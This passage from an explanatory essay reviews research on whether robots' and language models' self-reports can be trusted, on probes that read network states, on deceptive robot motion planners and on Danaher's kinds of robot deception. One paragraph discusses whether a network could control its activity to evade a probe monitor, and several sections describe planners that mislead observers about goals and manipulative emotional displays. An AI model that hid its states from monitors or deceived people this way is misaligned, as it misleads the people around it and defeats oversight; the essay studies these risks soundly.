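Lindsey's injections are harder to explain away like this because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues therefore asked what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with the words "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections. Yet they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was strange. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, they couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt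 from an injection.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models because outsiders can't access their internals. They conclude that the existing evidence doesn't establish introspection in language models, not that the models lack it. They also accept that a real inner monitor might detect a thought without detecting where it came from, so a model that confuses the two sources could still have such a monitor.

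A robot has good reason to stop when something unusual is happening. But if it reports "My camera has failed" both when the camera breaks and when someone hangs balloons in the corridor, a technician will make many unnecessary trips to check the camera.

### Looking at the machinery

Studies from September and October 2026 looked inside the networks to see how the reports arise. Zou, Sun and colleagues made Lindsey's task more exact in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They gave the model a prompt containing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". The prompt text was identical in every case, and guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

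| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Answering "position 6" takes more than a general sense that something is odd, which would be enough to answer "yes". Accuracy was low when the concept words were written into the text instead of injected, and below chance when the injected patterns were random ones of the same size. So the models were responding to particular changes inside them.

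Zou and colleagues then found which attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, were responsible. A group of 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two later "router" heads affected which position it named. The researchers then combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads in about 38 to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads in 3 to 5%.

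This supports Lindsey's view on privileged access, since the models couldn't have found the answer in the text. It is weaker evidence of the required second-order process, because a fire panel with a detector in each of ten rooms can also show where a fire is without one. The accuracy figures also overstate the models' general ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

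They would still make a poor fault alarm. If a cart with Gemma's figures developed an internal fault on 10 of 1,000 trips, it would correctly locate about 7 of the faults and raise about 120 false alarms on the other 990 trips.

Atkinson and colleagues studied how a model comes to report its decision weights accurately. In the later, accurate version of their model, information about a character's preferences appeared five or six layers earlier in the network than in the inaccurate version. They think it has to appear early enough for the parts of the network that produce words to use it. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its weights and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

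They also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They then measured how far the same parts of each model's network contributed to both choosing and reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This is evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the decision, and nobody has to understand a report to run the test. But the method can't certify that a single robot's reports are accurate. A model scoring 0.15, for example, would be about 0.7 standard deviations from both averages.

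*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for cases where an accurate report relies on something that merely correlates with the state it describes, rather than on the state itself. Suppose a cart charges every night and runs down steadily during the day. A network could learn to report the battery level from the clock. Its reports could be right for months, but they would be wrong if a technician fitted a fresh battery at noon.

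Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct examples leads to this kind of bypass. When they altered the internal value during training and required the model to report the altered value, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. For the cart, that would mean training the network with battery readings that don't match the time of day.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report facts about their own processing that a researcher can verify. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Geiping asked, for example, which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would be right once in 256 times. After training, models from several families answered such questions correctly much more often than chance, but they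 never learned to report what share of the work went to the leading expert.

The training labels had to come from the current version of the model, because learning to report its internal choices also changed those choices. Out-of-date labels would have rewarded the model for guessing from the text.

One of Geiping's tests is especially relevant to privileged access. When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences sometimes decide which one the network uses, even if the text is identical. The trained model usually named one of the two but was no better than chance at identifying which one the network had used, so in these cases it had learned what to expect from the text but could not report what had happened. When Geiping forced the network to use different experts, however, the model's reports followed the change more often than chance in most settings.

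Together, the four studies support Lindsey's narrow point that a language model's report can depend on its internal state. Suitable training makes this more likely. The studies also support the broader point made by Singh and colleagues that an accurate report can come from a source other than that state, and that a model can perform a task well while reporting badly on how it does it.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the results of Zou and colleagues. Herrewijnen and colleagues' warnings about explanations are better founded. They note that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, that the same model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next,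 and that a trivial change of wording can change its answer. A tester who moves the bed once and asks the cart once therefore learns little.

### Reading the state without asking

Engineers can use a probe instead of relying on the robot's words. A probe is a simple formula trained to estimate one quantity from a network's internal activity. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate how much of a task remained while the π0.5 model controlled a simulated arm in tasks such as putting fruit on a plate and pulling a book from a shelf.

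They started from recorded demonstrations. A moment t in a recording of length T gets the label

τ = 1 − t/T

which is 1 at the start and 0 at the end. Ten seconds into a 40-second job, it is 0.75. They ran the recorded images and instruction through the network and saved its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, z. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

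φ(z) = w · z + b

Training adjusts w and b until φ(z) is as close as possible to τ on average, and leaves the network unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on whole recordings held out of training, because neighbouring moments in one recording look almost alike.

A flexible enough probe can memorise any set of labels, so the researchers also trained more complex probes on shuffled labels. These did far worse than probes trained on the true labels, which is evidence that the network's activity carries the information.

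The simple probe accounted for 95% of the variation in time remaining. But when the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images of the pear demonstration, the reading hardly changed. It probably depended on the images rather than the instruction, so the probe would have shown good progress even if the robot was doing the wrong task.

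They trained another probe at a deeper layer, adding examples that paired the wrong instruction with the label "nothing done yet". This probe responded to the change of fruit, but explained only 33% of the variation in the original task. Part of that drop may come from the labels, which only roughly approximated progress because nobody could measure it.

Even the simple probe makes a useful alarm for a robot that has got stuck. The alarm compares the reading with the time that should remain:

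V = φ(z) − (1 − t / usual duration)

If a job usually takes 60 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 45 seconds. A reading of 0.60 then differs from the expected 0.25 by V = 0.35, which sets off the alarm if the limit is, say, 0.20. The researchers disturbed the arm's camera images with blur, noise, colour shifts and obstructions. They measured the chance that a detector would rank a disturbed run above a normal one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The probe scored 0.96. A detector trained on examples of disturbances scored 0.89 on types that weren't in its training, but it beat the probe on unfamiliar tasks, 0.92 to 0.85.

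All of this took place in simulation with one family of models. The label also measures time rather than achievement, so a cart delayed by a slow lift would look much like one that had lost its way.

### Why a readable quantity may not drive the action

A probe reading shows that the network's activity contains some information, but not whether the part that produces the movement uses it. The information may be like the hum of a cart's motor. A nurse can tell from the hum how fast the cart is going, but playing a recording of a faster hum won't speed up the cart.

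To test whether the activity a probe reads affects what the robot does, researchers change that activity and watch the robot. If the probe is φ(z) = w · z + b, adding Δ · w / (w · w) to the activity z changes the reading by exactly Δ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this method to raise the progress reading in π0.5 by 0.2, as if the arm had completed another fifth of the job. The change disappeared after the first layer, and the arm didn't start moving as it would at a later stage. But they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so a different change might have affected the movements.

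In a separate test with the same model, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction and let the arm run. The arm still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts, although the improved probe had shown that the network contained information about the instruction.

In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) traced where such information gets lost. They made simulated arms answer questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures, then trained probes to read the correct answer from each layer. In the VLA π0, the best probe on the language part was right 65% of the time and the best on the action part 55%. The arm did no better than guessing on questions about emotions, attributes, states and counting. Magma, another VLA, lost much less information between the two parts, where the best probes were right 75% and 73% of the time, and its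 arm answered the emotion questions correctly 72% of the time. The probe figures are for the best layer in each model, so they are slightly too high.

The loss matters for a robot that talks, because if its speech draws on the middle of the network and its arm movements draw on the end, it could name the right picture but put the cube on the wrong one. Kachaev and colleagues also gave text questions to the vision-language models that the VLAs were built from. In most categories, these models scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher than the VLAs did by acting, although the text questions weren't quite the same as the VLAs' tasks.

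Some of the quantities that a probe can read do drive the robot's movement. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that they could both read and steer physical quantities, such as an object's height after a planned movement, in OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA. Their method chooses a new steering direction for each situation. A probe that reads a quantity well may still fail to steer it, so an engineer has to test each quantity in each model.

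A network that could control its own internal activity might be able to hide things from a probe. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) looked for such control in four language models. Each model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score, without being told that the score came from a probe on its activity. The probe's output tended to rise even when the model received random scores, and any real control was small and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring about these models during a conversation, but it provides little evidence about a network rewarded over months of training for not triggering a monitor.

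### Comparing speech, logs and probes

No researchers in these experiments asked a robot about its own state and compared the answer with its log or a probe. The language models had no bodies, and the robot arms gave no spoken reports. The factory robot of Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues came closer, but its language model only reworded written facts rather than reporting on its own state. The evidence on robots that describe their own controllers is therefore indirect.

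A hospital could run the missing comparison itself, with the manufacturer's help. During 200 deliveries, a tester would ask the cart at random moments how far it had got, and save the answer, the log and a probe reading from the same instant. Suppose the cart has got stuck halfway down the corridor:

| The cart's answer | Probe reading | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly there" | Half the trip remains | The network holds better information than the speech uses |
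| "Nearly there" | Almost nothing remains | The network's own estimate is wrong, or the speech and the probe share a misleading cue |
| "I'm stuck halfway" | Almost nothing remains | The probe is reading the wrong thing |

The tester should also change something that people in the corridor can't see. For example, the tester could overwrite the stored battery level in a test copy of the software and leave the clock and camera images unchanged. If the cart bases its battery report on the time of day, the report won't change. The tester should then have a second model answer the same questions from the camera images alone. If it does as well as the cart, the cart's reports may be accurate, but they provide no more information than a camera on the wall could.

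### How far to trust each kind of report

A robot's report about its own state deserves trust only as far as someone has checked that kind of report, on that robot, against something other than the robot's own words.

| Kind of report | How far to trust it |
|---|---|
| Logged fact, such as the battery level or a planner's goal | Rely on it if a template copies it from a current log entry. If a language model words it, have software compare the number or place name with the log first. |
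| Computed estimate, such as confidence or progress | Rely on it once the figures have matched outcomes over many runs, including unusual ones. Until then, use a low figure as a reason to look and ignore a high one. |
| Reason for an action | Treat it as a suggestion about where to look. Believe it only after repeated tests in which removing the cause changed the action. |
| Claim to feel something | Don't use it as evidence of a feeling or a fault. Look for a measurable fact behind it, such as a late delivery. |

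However well these reports describe the cart, they are not a reason to step in front of it, because whether that is safe depends on what the cart will do next.

The porter can accept the battery level, check the door instead of weighing up the 80%, and ignore the worry. Moving the bed is sensible anyway, and it also tests the reason the cart gave for not moving. If the cart still doesn't move, the porter should call the technician.

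## Robots that mislead, on purpose or by design

Most of the false signals described so far came from faults, such as a lamp that signaled a route the planner had dropped, but people can also design robots to mislead. They can use the observer model for this, since a planner that estimates what a watcher believes can hide the robot's goal as easily as reveal it.

### Hiding the goal

In the earlier example with goals L and R, suppose the robot is bound for R but first drives to (−0.5, 2), halfway along the straight path to L. It is then 2.06 from L and 2.50 from R, so an observer with k = 5 gives R a probability of

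1 / (1 + exp(−5 · (2.06 − 2.50))) = 0.10

The whole trip is 4.56 units, 10.6% longer than the straight path. The table compares this detour with some others, all ending at R.

| Point the robot passes through | Extra distance | P(R) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.7% | 0.98 |
| (0.5, 2), on the straight path | 0% | 0.90 |
| (0, 2) | 2.7% | 0.50 |
| (−0.5, 2) | 10.6% | 0.10 |
| (−1, 2) | 22.8% | 0.02 |

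With the same 2.7% of extra distance, the robot can either make the observer almost certain of its goal or leave her guessing. It has to travel farther to convince her of the wrong goal. If it detours through (−0.5, 2), she doesn't begin to favour R until it has covered 63% of its route.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, automate this by having the planner look for the path that minimises

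∫ P(G* | path up to t) dt

where G* is again the true goal. With two goals, the result is a path that exaggerates towards the wrong one. They also describe an ambiguous path, which keeps the two probabilities as close together as possible, and a switching path, which points to each goal in turn. When they asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, 67% of the drawings exaggerated towards the wrong goal.

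A planner that works out what the visitor will infer can also use that calculation to avoid deceiving her by accident. For example, a cart that swings left around a laundry trolley may look to her as if it is turning into Ward 4.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a planner that reveals a robot's goal to some observers and hides it from others, depending on where they stand. In one scene, a path that feinted towards a decoy gave the goal away because it briefly crossed the view of the observer it was supposed to mislead. An alternative path stayed out of her view. A cart with such a planner could make its goal clear to a nurse behind it while misleading a visitor in front.

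### How many people it fools, and for how long

In an online study, Dragan and colleagues showed 234 people a video of a dot that stopped partway along its path and asked them where it was going. The planner's exaggerated path fooled far more people than a straight one. Even at the last stopping point, when the dot had turned towards its real goal, only 65% of viewers named that goal. A video of a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles had a similar effect on another group.

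A comparison with 313 people confirmed that exaggeration deceives best, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model predicts that people watching the ambiguous path will be unsure of the goal. Many were, but a large number were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals when it was moving straight up the middle. So a robot that only withholds its goal can still make people confident in a false belief.

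Later planners deceive for longer. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) tested a planner that searches for the best deceptive path overall. In its user study, people guessed the goal wrong ten times as often with this planner as with an ordinary path, and twice as often as with the 2015 method. The 2015 method revealed the goal after a quarter of the path, while the newer planner was still misleading people at the halfway point.

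People adapt to deceptive movements. In another experiment by Dragan and colleagues, 51 people watched six movements in a row, guessing the goal halfway through each and then seeing the true goal. The first time, the exaggerated path fooled everyone and the ambiguous one about 40%. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path had lost much of its effect and was significantly less deceptive than the ambiguous one.

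When there are two possible goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one becomes as informative as an honest robot once people notice. To stay deceptive, it has to be honest half the time, because its signal then carries no information. A third group saw a robot that lied in the first round and then mixed lies with clear, truthful movement. This robot fooled people more often overall than either of the other robots, and participants were still inclined to believe it in the sixth round.

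*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) extended this to 20 rounds with a simulated mobile robot and 60 students. The robot had four kinds of path, one of them straight to the goal. For one group, it chose a path at random. For the other, each time it used a path, it shifted half of that path's probability to paths it had used less. Participants moved a slider towards the goal they expected, and the researchers scored the slider's average distance from the true goal on a scale of 0 to 1.

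With the adaptive robot, the average error was 0.57 in the first round and 0.50 in the last. With the random robot, the error fell over time. Ayub and colleagues conclude that the adaptive robot can deceive people in the long run, but someone who left the slider in the middle would also score 0.50. After the first round, the adaptive robot mostly kept people uninformed rather than making them believe something false.

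### What people think of a robot that tricks them

Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a real robot arm. Players had to work out which of two bottles the arm was going for and grab that bottle first. After two honest practice rounds, the arm feinted. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch out.

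Players rated the robot a better adversary afterwards but trusted it less. One player's trust didn't drop, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed about the rules but said they now knew it could trick them. The sample is tiny, but three players invented mechanical excuses for the robot's behavior, and people who explain a trick away can't report it. Anyone who relies on complaints to discover deception could miss such cases.

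In the 20-round game, everyone in the adaptive group thought the robot's movements were intentional. They gave it 6.1 out of 7 for entertainment, 6.8 for intelligence and 2.2 for trust. Nobody rated an honest robot for comparison, so we can't tell how much the deception affected these scores.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and whisking it away. The researchers gave a robot arm a 55-centimetre rod with a toy cone held on by magnets, and programmed it with five such tricks, including bouncing the cone sideways and swinging it away in a large arc. Each of the 90 people in the analysis received the cone once with tricks and once without, in random order and with no warning about deception.

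The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging, and people rated the robot as more competent, but they also trusted it less and felt less safe. Trust fell even though the deception was nearly harmless, since the robot always handed over the cone in the end. In a hospital corridor, where people haven't come for entertainment, such tricks would reduce trust with little benefit.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

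Most robots that mislead people don't feint. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher defines robot deception as a signal that violates the expectations people usually have of such signals and serves some ulterior end, either the robot's own or someone else's. He divides it by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world. For example, a cart might announce that a lift is out of order so that people leave it free.
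- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has.

Danaher thinks the first kind raises no special problem, because whatever rules apply to human liars should apply to robots. More surprisingly, he claims that the second kind usually isn't deception.

A companion robot might say it is sad when its owner leaves. Danaher argues that nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings, so behaviour is the best evidence we have for them, in people as well as robots. In his view, if the robot consistently behaves as though it were sad, its owner is justified in treating the sadness as genuine, and the statement is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. He takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

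Danaher's view has some force against critics who are sure that a robot's feelings must be fake, but behaviour is weaker evidence when a company has designed it to resemble sadness. A manufacturer could add a slower walk and a quieter voice, and on Danaher's test this would make the robot's claim to be sad more credible, even if a timer triggered the behaviour. Once a technician had found the timer, the behaviour would be worth little as evidence. *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* adds that although Danaher presents his theory as an ethical one, he never considers whether this kind of deception is right or wrong.

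An easier case is Danaher's example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. The averted eyes are a false signal, whatever the robot feels. It is less clear how his definition applies to a robot that has no eyes and carries a camera behind dark plastic. The definition requires a signal, and this robot may only be failing to disclose the camera, though the difference would hardly matter to someone being filmed in a hospital gown.

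He considers hidden state deception the most serious kind because it can be a form of betrayal. A companion robot that shares someone's life takes on duties of loyalty, much as a friend does, and secretly recording its owner for a company violates them. He thinks the duties of self-driving cars and robot baristas come mostly from contracts and user agreements. The same is presumably true of a delivery cart, but the visitor has signed no agreement, so she has to rely on ordinary moral and legal rules.

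The second and third kinds can also overlap. *RoboLeaks*, a 2025 conference paper by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, cites an objection by Sætra that people infer hidden states from superficial cues, so the two kinds are connected. A robot that feints towards L, for example, uses the same swerve to suggest an intention it lacks and to conceal the one it has. The distinction is still useful as a checklist, because an assessor who asks only what a robot pretends to have could miss a hidden camera.

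### Which kinds people condemn

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three stories, rated how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval from −100 to +100.

| Kind | Story | Result |
|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her husband, who is dead, will be home soon | Approved on the whole |
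| Superficial state | A shop robot helping to carry a couch complains that it will feel sore tomorrow, and a colleague relieves it of the job | About as deceptive as the first, but not approved |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films the guest | Most deceptive and least approved |

People who read about the cleaning robot also often blamed someone other than the robot.

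The ranking matches Danaher's view that concealment is the worst kind of deception, but the stories differ in many other ways. One lie spares a sick woman grief, while the secret filming invades a guest's privacy. If a robot lied about the husband to sell the woman something, or hid its face-tracking to avoid spoiling a surprise party, the ranking might well reverse. A fairer test would keep the setting and motive the same and change only what the robot misrepresents.

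People found the complaining robot's pretence about as deceptive as an outright lie, but they had read in the story that the robot couldn't have feelings. The result may therefore not count against Danaher's argument, which is about people who have only the robot's behaviour to go on.

### The case for and against emotional displays

A robot can quickly convey its state with a smile or sigh. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant robot that hesitates before taking a plate, which gives the diner time to object. Another robot might smile to show that people can approach it. People can understand these signals without learning a colour code. Danaher cites Damiano and Dumouchel, who argue that emotional cues exist to help two parties coordinate, so their truth depends on how well they do that rather than on a feeling behind them.

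Berzuk and colleagues are much more worried that designers can exploit the displays, which activate social instincts that people can't easily switch off. In one study they cite, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Another robot shared "secrets" of its own to get people to reveal personal information. A robot can also close its eyes to suggest that it isn't watching while it continues to observe through cameras elsewhere.

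A notice saying "This robot has no feelings" may not stop people from responding to the robot emotionally. Berzuk and colleagues point out that people get attached to film characters they know don't exist. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases where people understand that something is a machine but still respond to it emotionally. "Deception" seems a stretch, because the person has no false belief, but the influence on people is real and disclosure doesn't remove it.

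Both sides have a point because a display can carry two messages. The restaurant robot's hesitation suggests that it will wait, and perhaps also that it feels unsure. Testers can check the first message by reaching for the plate. If the robot stops, the display is useful and accurate about what the diner needs to know. If it takes the plate anyway, the hesitation is misleading, whether or not the diner reads feelings into it. A designer can keep most of the benefit by tying each expression to something the robot will do and choosing the least emotional expression that works.

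Esposito and colleagues propose that robots should show signs of nervousness when they tell white lies. In their planned experiment, a robot gives students undeserved praise during a code-breaking game. In one condition it looks afraid, blinks 50% more often, raises the pitch of its voice by 10 to 15 hertz and hesitates for up to half a second. They expect these signs to make the lie more transparent and the robot more humanlike, and to limit the loss of trust.

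They haven't run the experiment, and there are reasons to doubt the idea. The same paper reports that most human cues to lying are unreliable, with higher pitch and wider pupils among the few exceptions. The robot may not actually be nervous, so it would be using one false signal to reveal another. Students might also learn to assume that a calm robot is truthful, which any manufacturer could exploit by leaving the nervousness out.

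### Levels of human-likeness

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes sorting robots by how human they are made to seem. It defines agency as acting independently towards goals, and selfhood as having a lasting identity with its own feelings or desires.

| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
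|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A vacuum cleaner or delivery robot that doesn't speak | For machinelike jobs |
| 1 | Some human features, while making clear that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | As the standard for most uses |
| 2 | Human features and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | Human features, agency and selfhood | "I will miss you if you die", said to prevent a suicide | In rare emergencies |

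The proposal helps designers ask whether the job needs the level they have chosen. The cart that told the porter it was "worried about being late" was at level 3 on this scale, and a late lunch does not justify that level.

The scale is less useful for measuring how misleading a robot is. The cart leaves level 0 as soon as it says "turning left", although speech is one of the clearest ways to announce a turn. If it stays silent but carries a hidden camera, it remains at level 0, even though people in the survey condemned secret filming most. Babel and colleagues meant to classify only human-likeness, and they call the framework a preliminary draft. An assessor would need a separate check for concealed capacities.

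People may also expect humanlike language from a robot whatever its designers intend. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks almost like a woman. Each person read descriptions of ten things the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect it to give.

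The researchers classed 64% of the explanations for the wheeled robot as anthropomorphic, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The link with appearance was weak (a correlation of 0.18), and the high share for even the wheeled robot is more striking. But the researchers defined "anthropomorphic" broadly. They counted "The fridge was empty" because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. People could expect either explanation without thinking that the robot has a mind.

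Almost nobody expected the robots to mention feelings; only four of the 1,800 explanations did. Kopecka and Such asked what people expected rather than what they would find most useful, but the result gives designers little reason to add worry or sadness to a robot's explanations.

The more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to say that the user had asked for the action. People mentioned sensors and scanning most often for the wheeled robot. If a hospital replaced its cart with a humanoid, visitors might therefore be more likely to assume that the robot had decided for itself to enter a room, and less likely to think it was scanning them. The humanoid would have to state plainly that a nurse had sent it and that its cameras were on.

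## Testing and approving a robot before it works around people

Before the cart carries lunches past visitors, someone at the hospital has to approve it. That person needs to know how often each signal is true and how often people understand it. A single score, such as the share of visitors who got past without a near miss, doesn't show either rate.

### Truth and understanding

Suppose the cart turns after 98% of its turn signals (an invented figure) and 77% of people understand the signal, the same share that recognised the talking humanoid's turn announcement in the Munich study. In that study, 33% recognised the yellow light. If people understand true and false signals equally often, the signal correctly informs 0.98 × 0.77 = 75% of people and misleads 0.02 × 0.77 = 1.5%, who understand it when it is false.

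| | Humanoid (77% understand) | Yellow light (33% understand) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly informed | 75% | 32% |
| Misled by a false signal | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Did not understand | 23% | 67% |

A clearer signal therefore does more harm when it is false. The humanoid's signal would have to be true 99.1% of the time to mislead no more people than the yellow light does.

That doesn't make the dim light the better choice. Let t be the share of signals that are true and u the share of people who understand them. If b is the benefit to each person the signal informs and c is the harm to each person it misleads, the average gain per person is

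u · [t · b − (1 − t) · c]

Clarity only multiplies the quantity in brackets. With t = 0.98, that quantity is positive as long as the harm of misleading one person is less than 49 times the benefit of informing one. In that case, the hospital should make the signal as clear as it can. If the harm is greater, a clearer signal makes things worse, and the hospital should leave it off until the manufacturer has made it more reliable. With t = 0.999, the limit rises to 999 times.

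The independence assumption could easily be wrong. The cart may give most of its false signals at a crowded ward door, where people watch it more closely than in an empty corridor. Without the assumption, the humanoid's signal would correctly inform between 75% and 77% of people, a range too narrow to matter much, but it could mislead anywhere from 0% to 2%. A tester should therefore measure understanding in the places where false signals occur.

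Of the 23% who don't understand the humanoid's signal, some will miss it and others may take it as an invitation to go ahead. The tester therefore has to record what people thought the signal meant as well as whether they were right.

The 98% also leaves out turns the cart makes without signalling. Suppose the cart passes the ward door 1,000 times. It lights its arrow on 300 passes and turns on 294 of them, and it also turns 6 times without lighting the arrow. Then 2% of its signals are false, and 2% of its turns come without warning. But those 12 mismatches are 1.2% of all 1,000 passes, and adding 10,000 trips down a corridor with no doors would lower the mismatch rate to 0.1%. A manufacturer that quotes a mismatch rate should say what it divided the mismatches by.

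### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester watches 300 signalled turns and finds no mismatch. If the cart's real mismatch rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

After 300 runs with no mismatches, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate of false signals is below about 1%. A cart that makes 1,000 signalled turns a week could pass this test and still give nearly ten false signals a week. When every run is clean, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One mismatch in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. Six mismatches raise it to about 3.9%, although the observed rate is the 2% in the example.

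The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester does 30 runs a day for ten days, and some faults, such as a dirty camera, last all day. The usual correction for grouped data divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same day. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as only about 77 independent runs, and the limit rises to roughly 3.8%. Spreading the 300 runs over more days, doors and carts would give the hospital more information.

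Ordinary deliveries and tests with staged problems need separate totals. A tester who repeatedly pushes beds into the doorway learns how the cart fails, but the failure rate in those runs is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary deliveries. A simulator can supply thousands of runs overnight, but they put an upper bound only on the failure rate in simulation.

The measured share of people who understand a signal also has a margin of error. If 77 out of 100 people tested understand it, the share among all the hospital's visitors is probably between 68% and 84%, provided that the 100 resemble those visitors.

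### Comparing legible planners fairly

If the cart's path is part of its signal, the hospital may have to choose between planners. Developers usually test a new planner against an older one by having each produce a path to the same goal and asking people to guess the goal. They rate the planner whose path leads to more correct guesses as better.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing ten methods two at a time takes 45 experiments. Each experiment also uses just one movement between two points to evaluate a whole method.

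The researchers designed a fixed set of movements by hand, without using any of the ten methods, and asked people to guess the goal of each one. They defined a movement's legibility as the share of correct guesses. Then they scored the same movements with each method's formula and calculated how well its ranking matched the ranking from people's guesses. Anyone can later add another method to the comparison without recruiting new participants.

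In the first test, 640 people watched videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. The videos showed eight movements, each up to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way. The correlations between the formulas' scores and people's responses were mostly around 0.5, so the formulas are not a safe substitute for asking people. The one exception, by Busch and colleagues, uses human guesses in its score, so it takes as much work as the user study it would replace. Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a formula by Bodden and colleagues based on the direction of the hand's movement.

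Some formulas ranked the movements backwards because they subtract points for a long path, and a clip that shows more of the movement has a longer path but is easier to guess. The comparison also pools early and late clips, so a formula that measured only how much of the movement people had seen would probably do quite well. Comparing clips that stop at the same point would be fairer.

In the second test, 102 people watched a simulated arm make two movements, each filmed from three angles. The angle affected how many people guessed correctly, but eight of the ten formulas scored a movement the same from every angle. Six clips are too few to rank the formulas, but they are enough to show that a hospital should film its cart from a visitor's eye level.

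A fixed set of paths can't show what a planner will do when it is free to choose its own. Dragan and colleagues' formula did about as well as most of the others in the first test, yet it favours very long detours unless extra distance is limited. The hospital could use a fixed set to pick the two or three best planners, then let them choose their own paths in a real corridor with people walking towards them. Conflict-resolution time would be a useful measure there, if the tester commits to it beforehand. All the planners need the same top speed and the same allowance for extra distance, since a planner that can add 20% to its route will usually look more legible than one that can add 3%.

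### Video tests and live tests

Much of the evidence on robot signals comes from people watching screens. Jamy Li's survey *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) covered 33 experiments that compared physically present robots with robots or characters on a screen. People generally found a robot more persuasive, and viewed it more positively, when it was in the room with them. Whether a robot on a screen was real or virtual made little difference.

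Those experiments were mostly about social responses rather than guessing where a robot will go. They are a good reason not to rely on trust or comfort ratings from videos. The closest evidence on how well people understand a robot's intentions comes from the Munich study, where legibility was lower in the museum trial than in the online survey, though the two tested different people.

Video tests probably overstate how well text and lamps work, because viewers have nothing else to look at and know that something is about to happen. They may understate how well movement works, since speed and distance are harder to judge on a screen. If so, the best signal on video may not be the best one in a real corridor. Video is still useful for ruling out bad designs, because a lamp that confuses people who are staring at it is unlikely to be clearer to someone trying to find a hospital ward.

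Tests of false signals belong in virtual reality, or in a corridor with a very slow, padded cart and volunteers who have agreed to the test, because a tester can't ethically mislead visitors into a cart's path to find out what they do.

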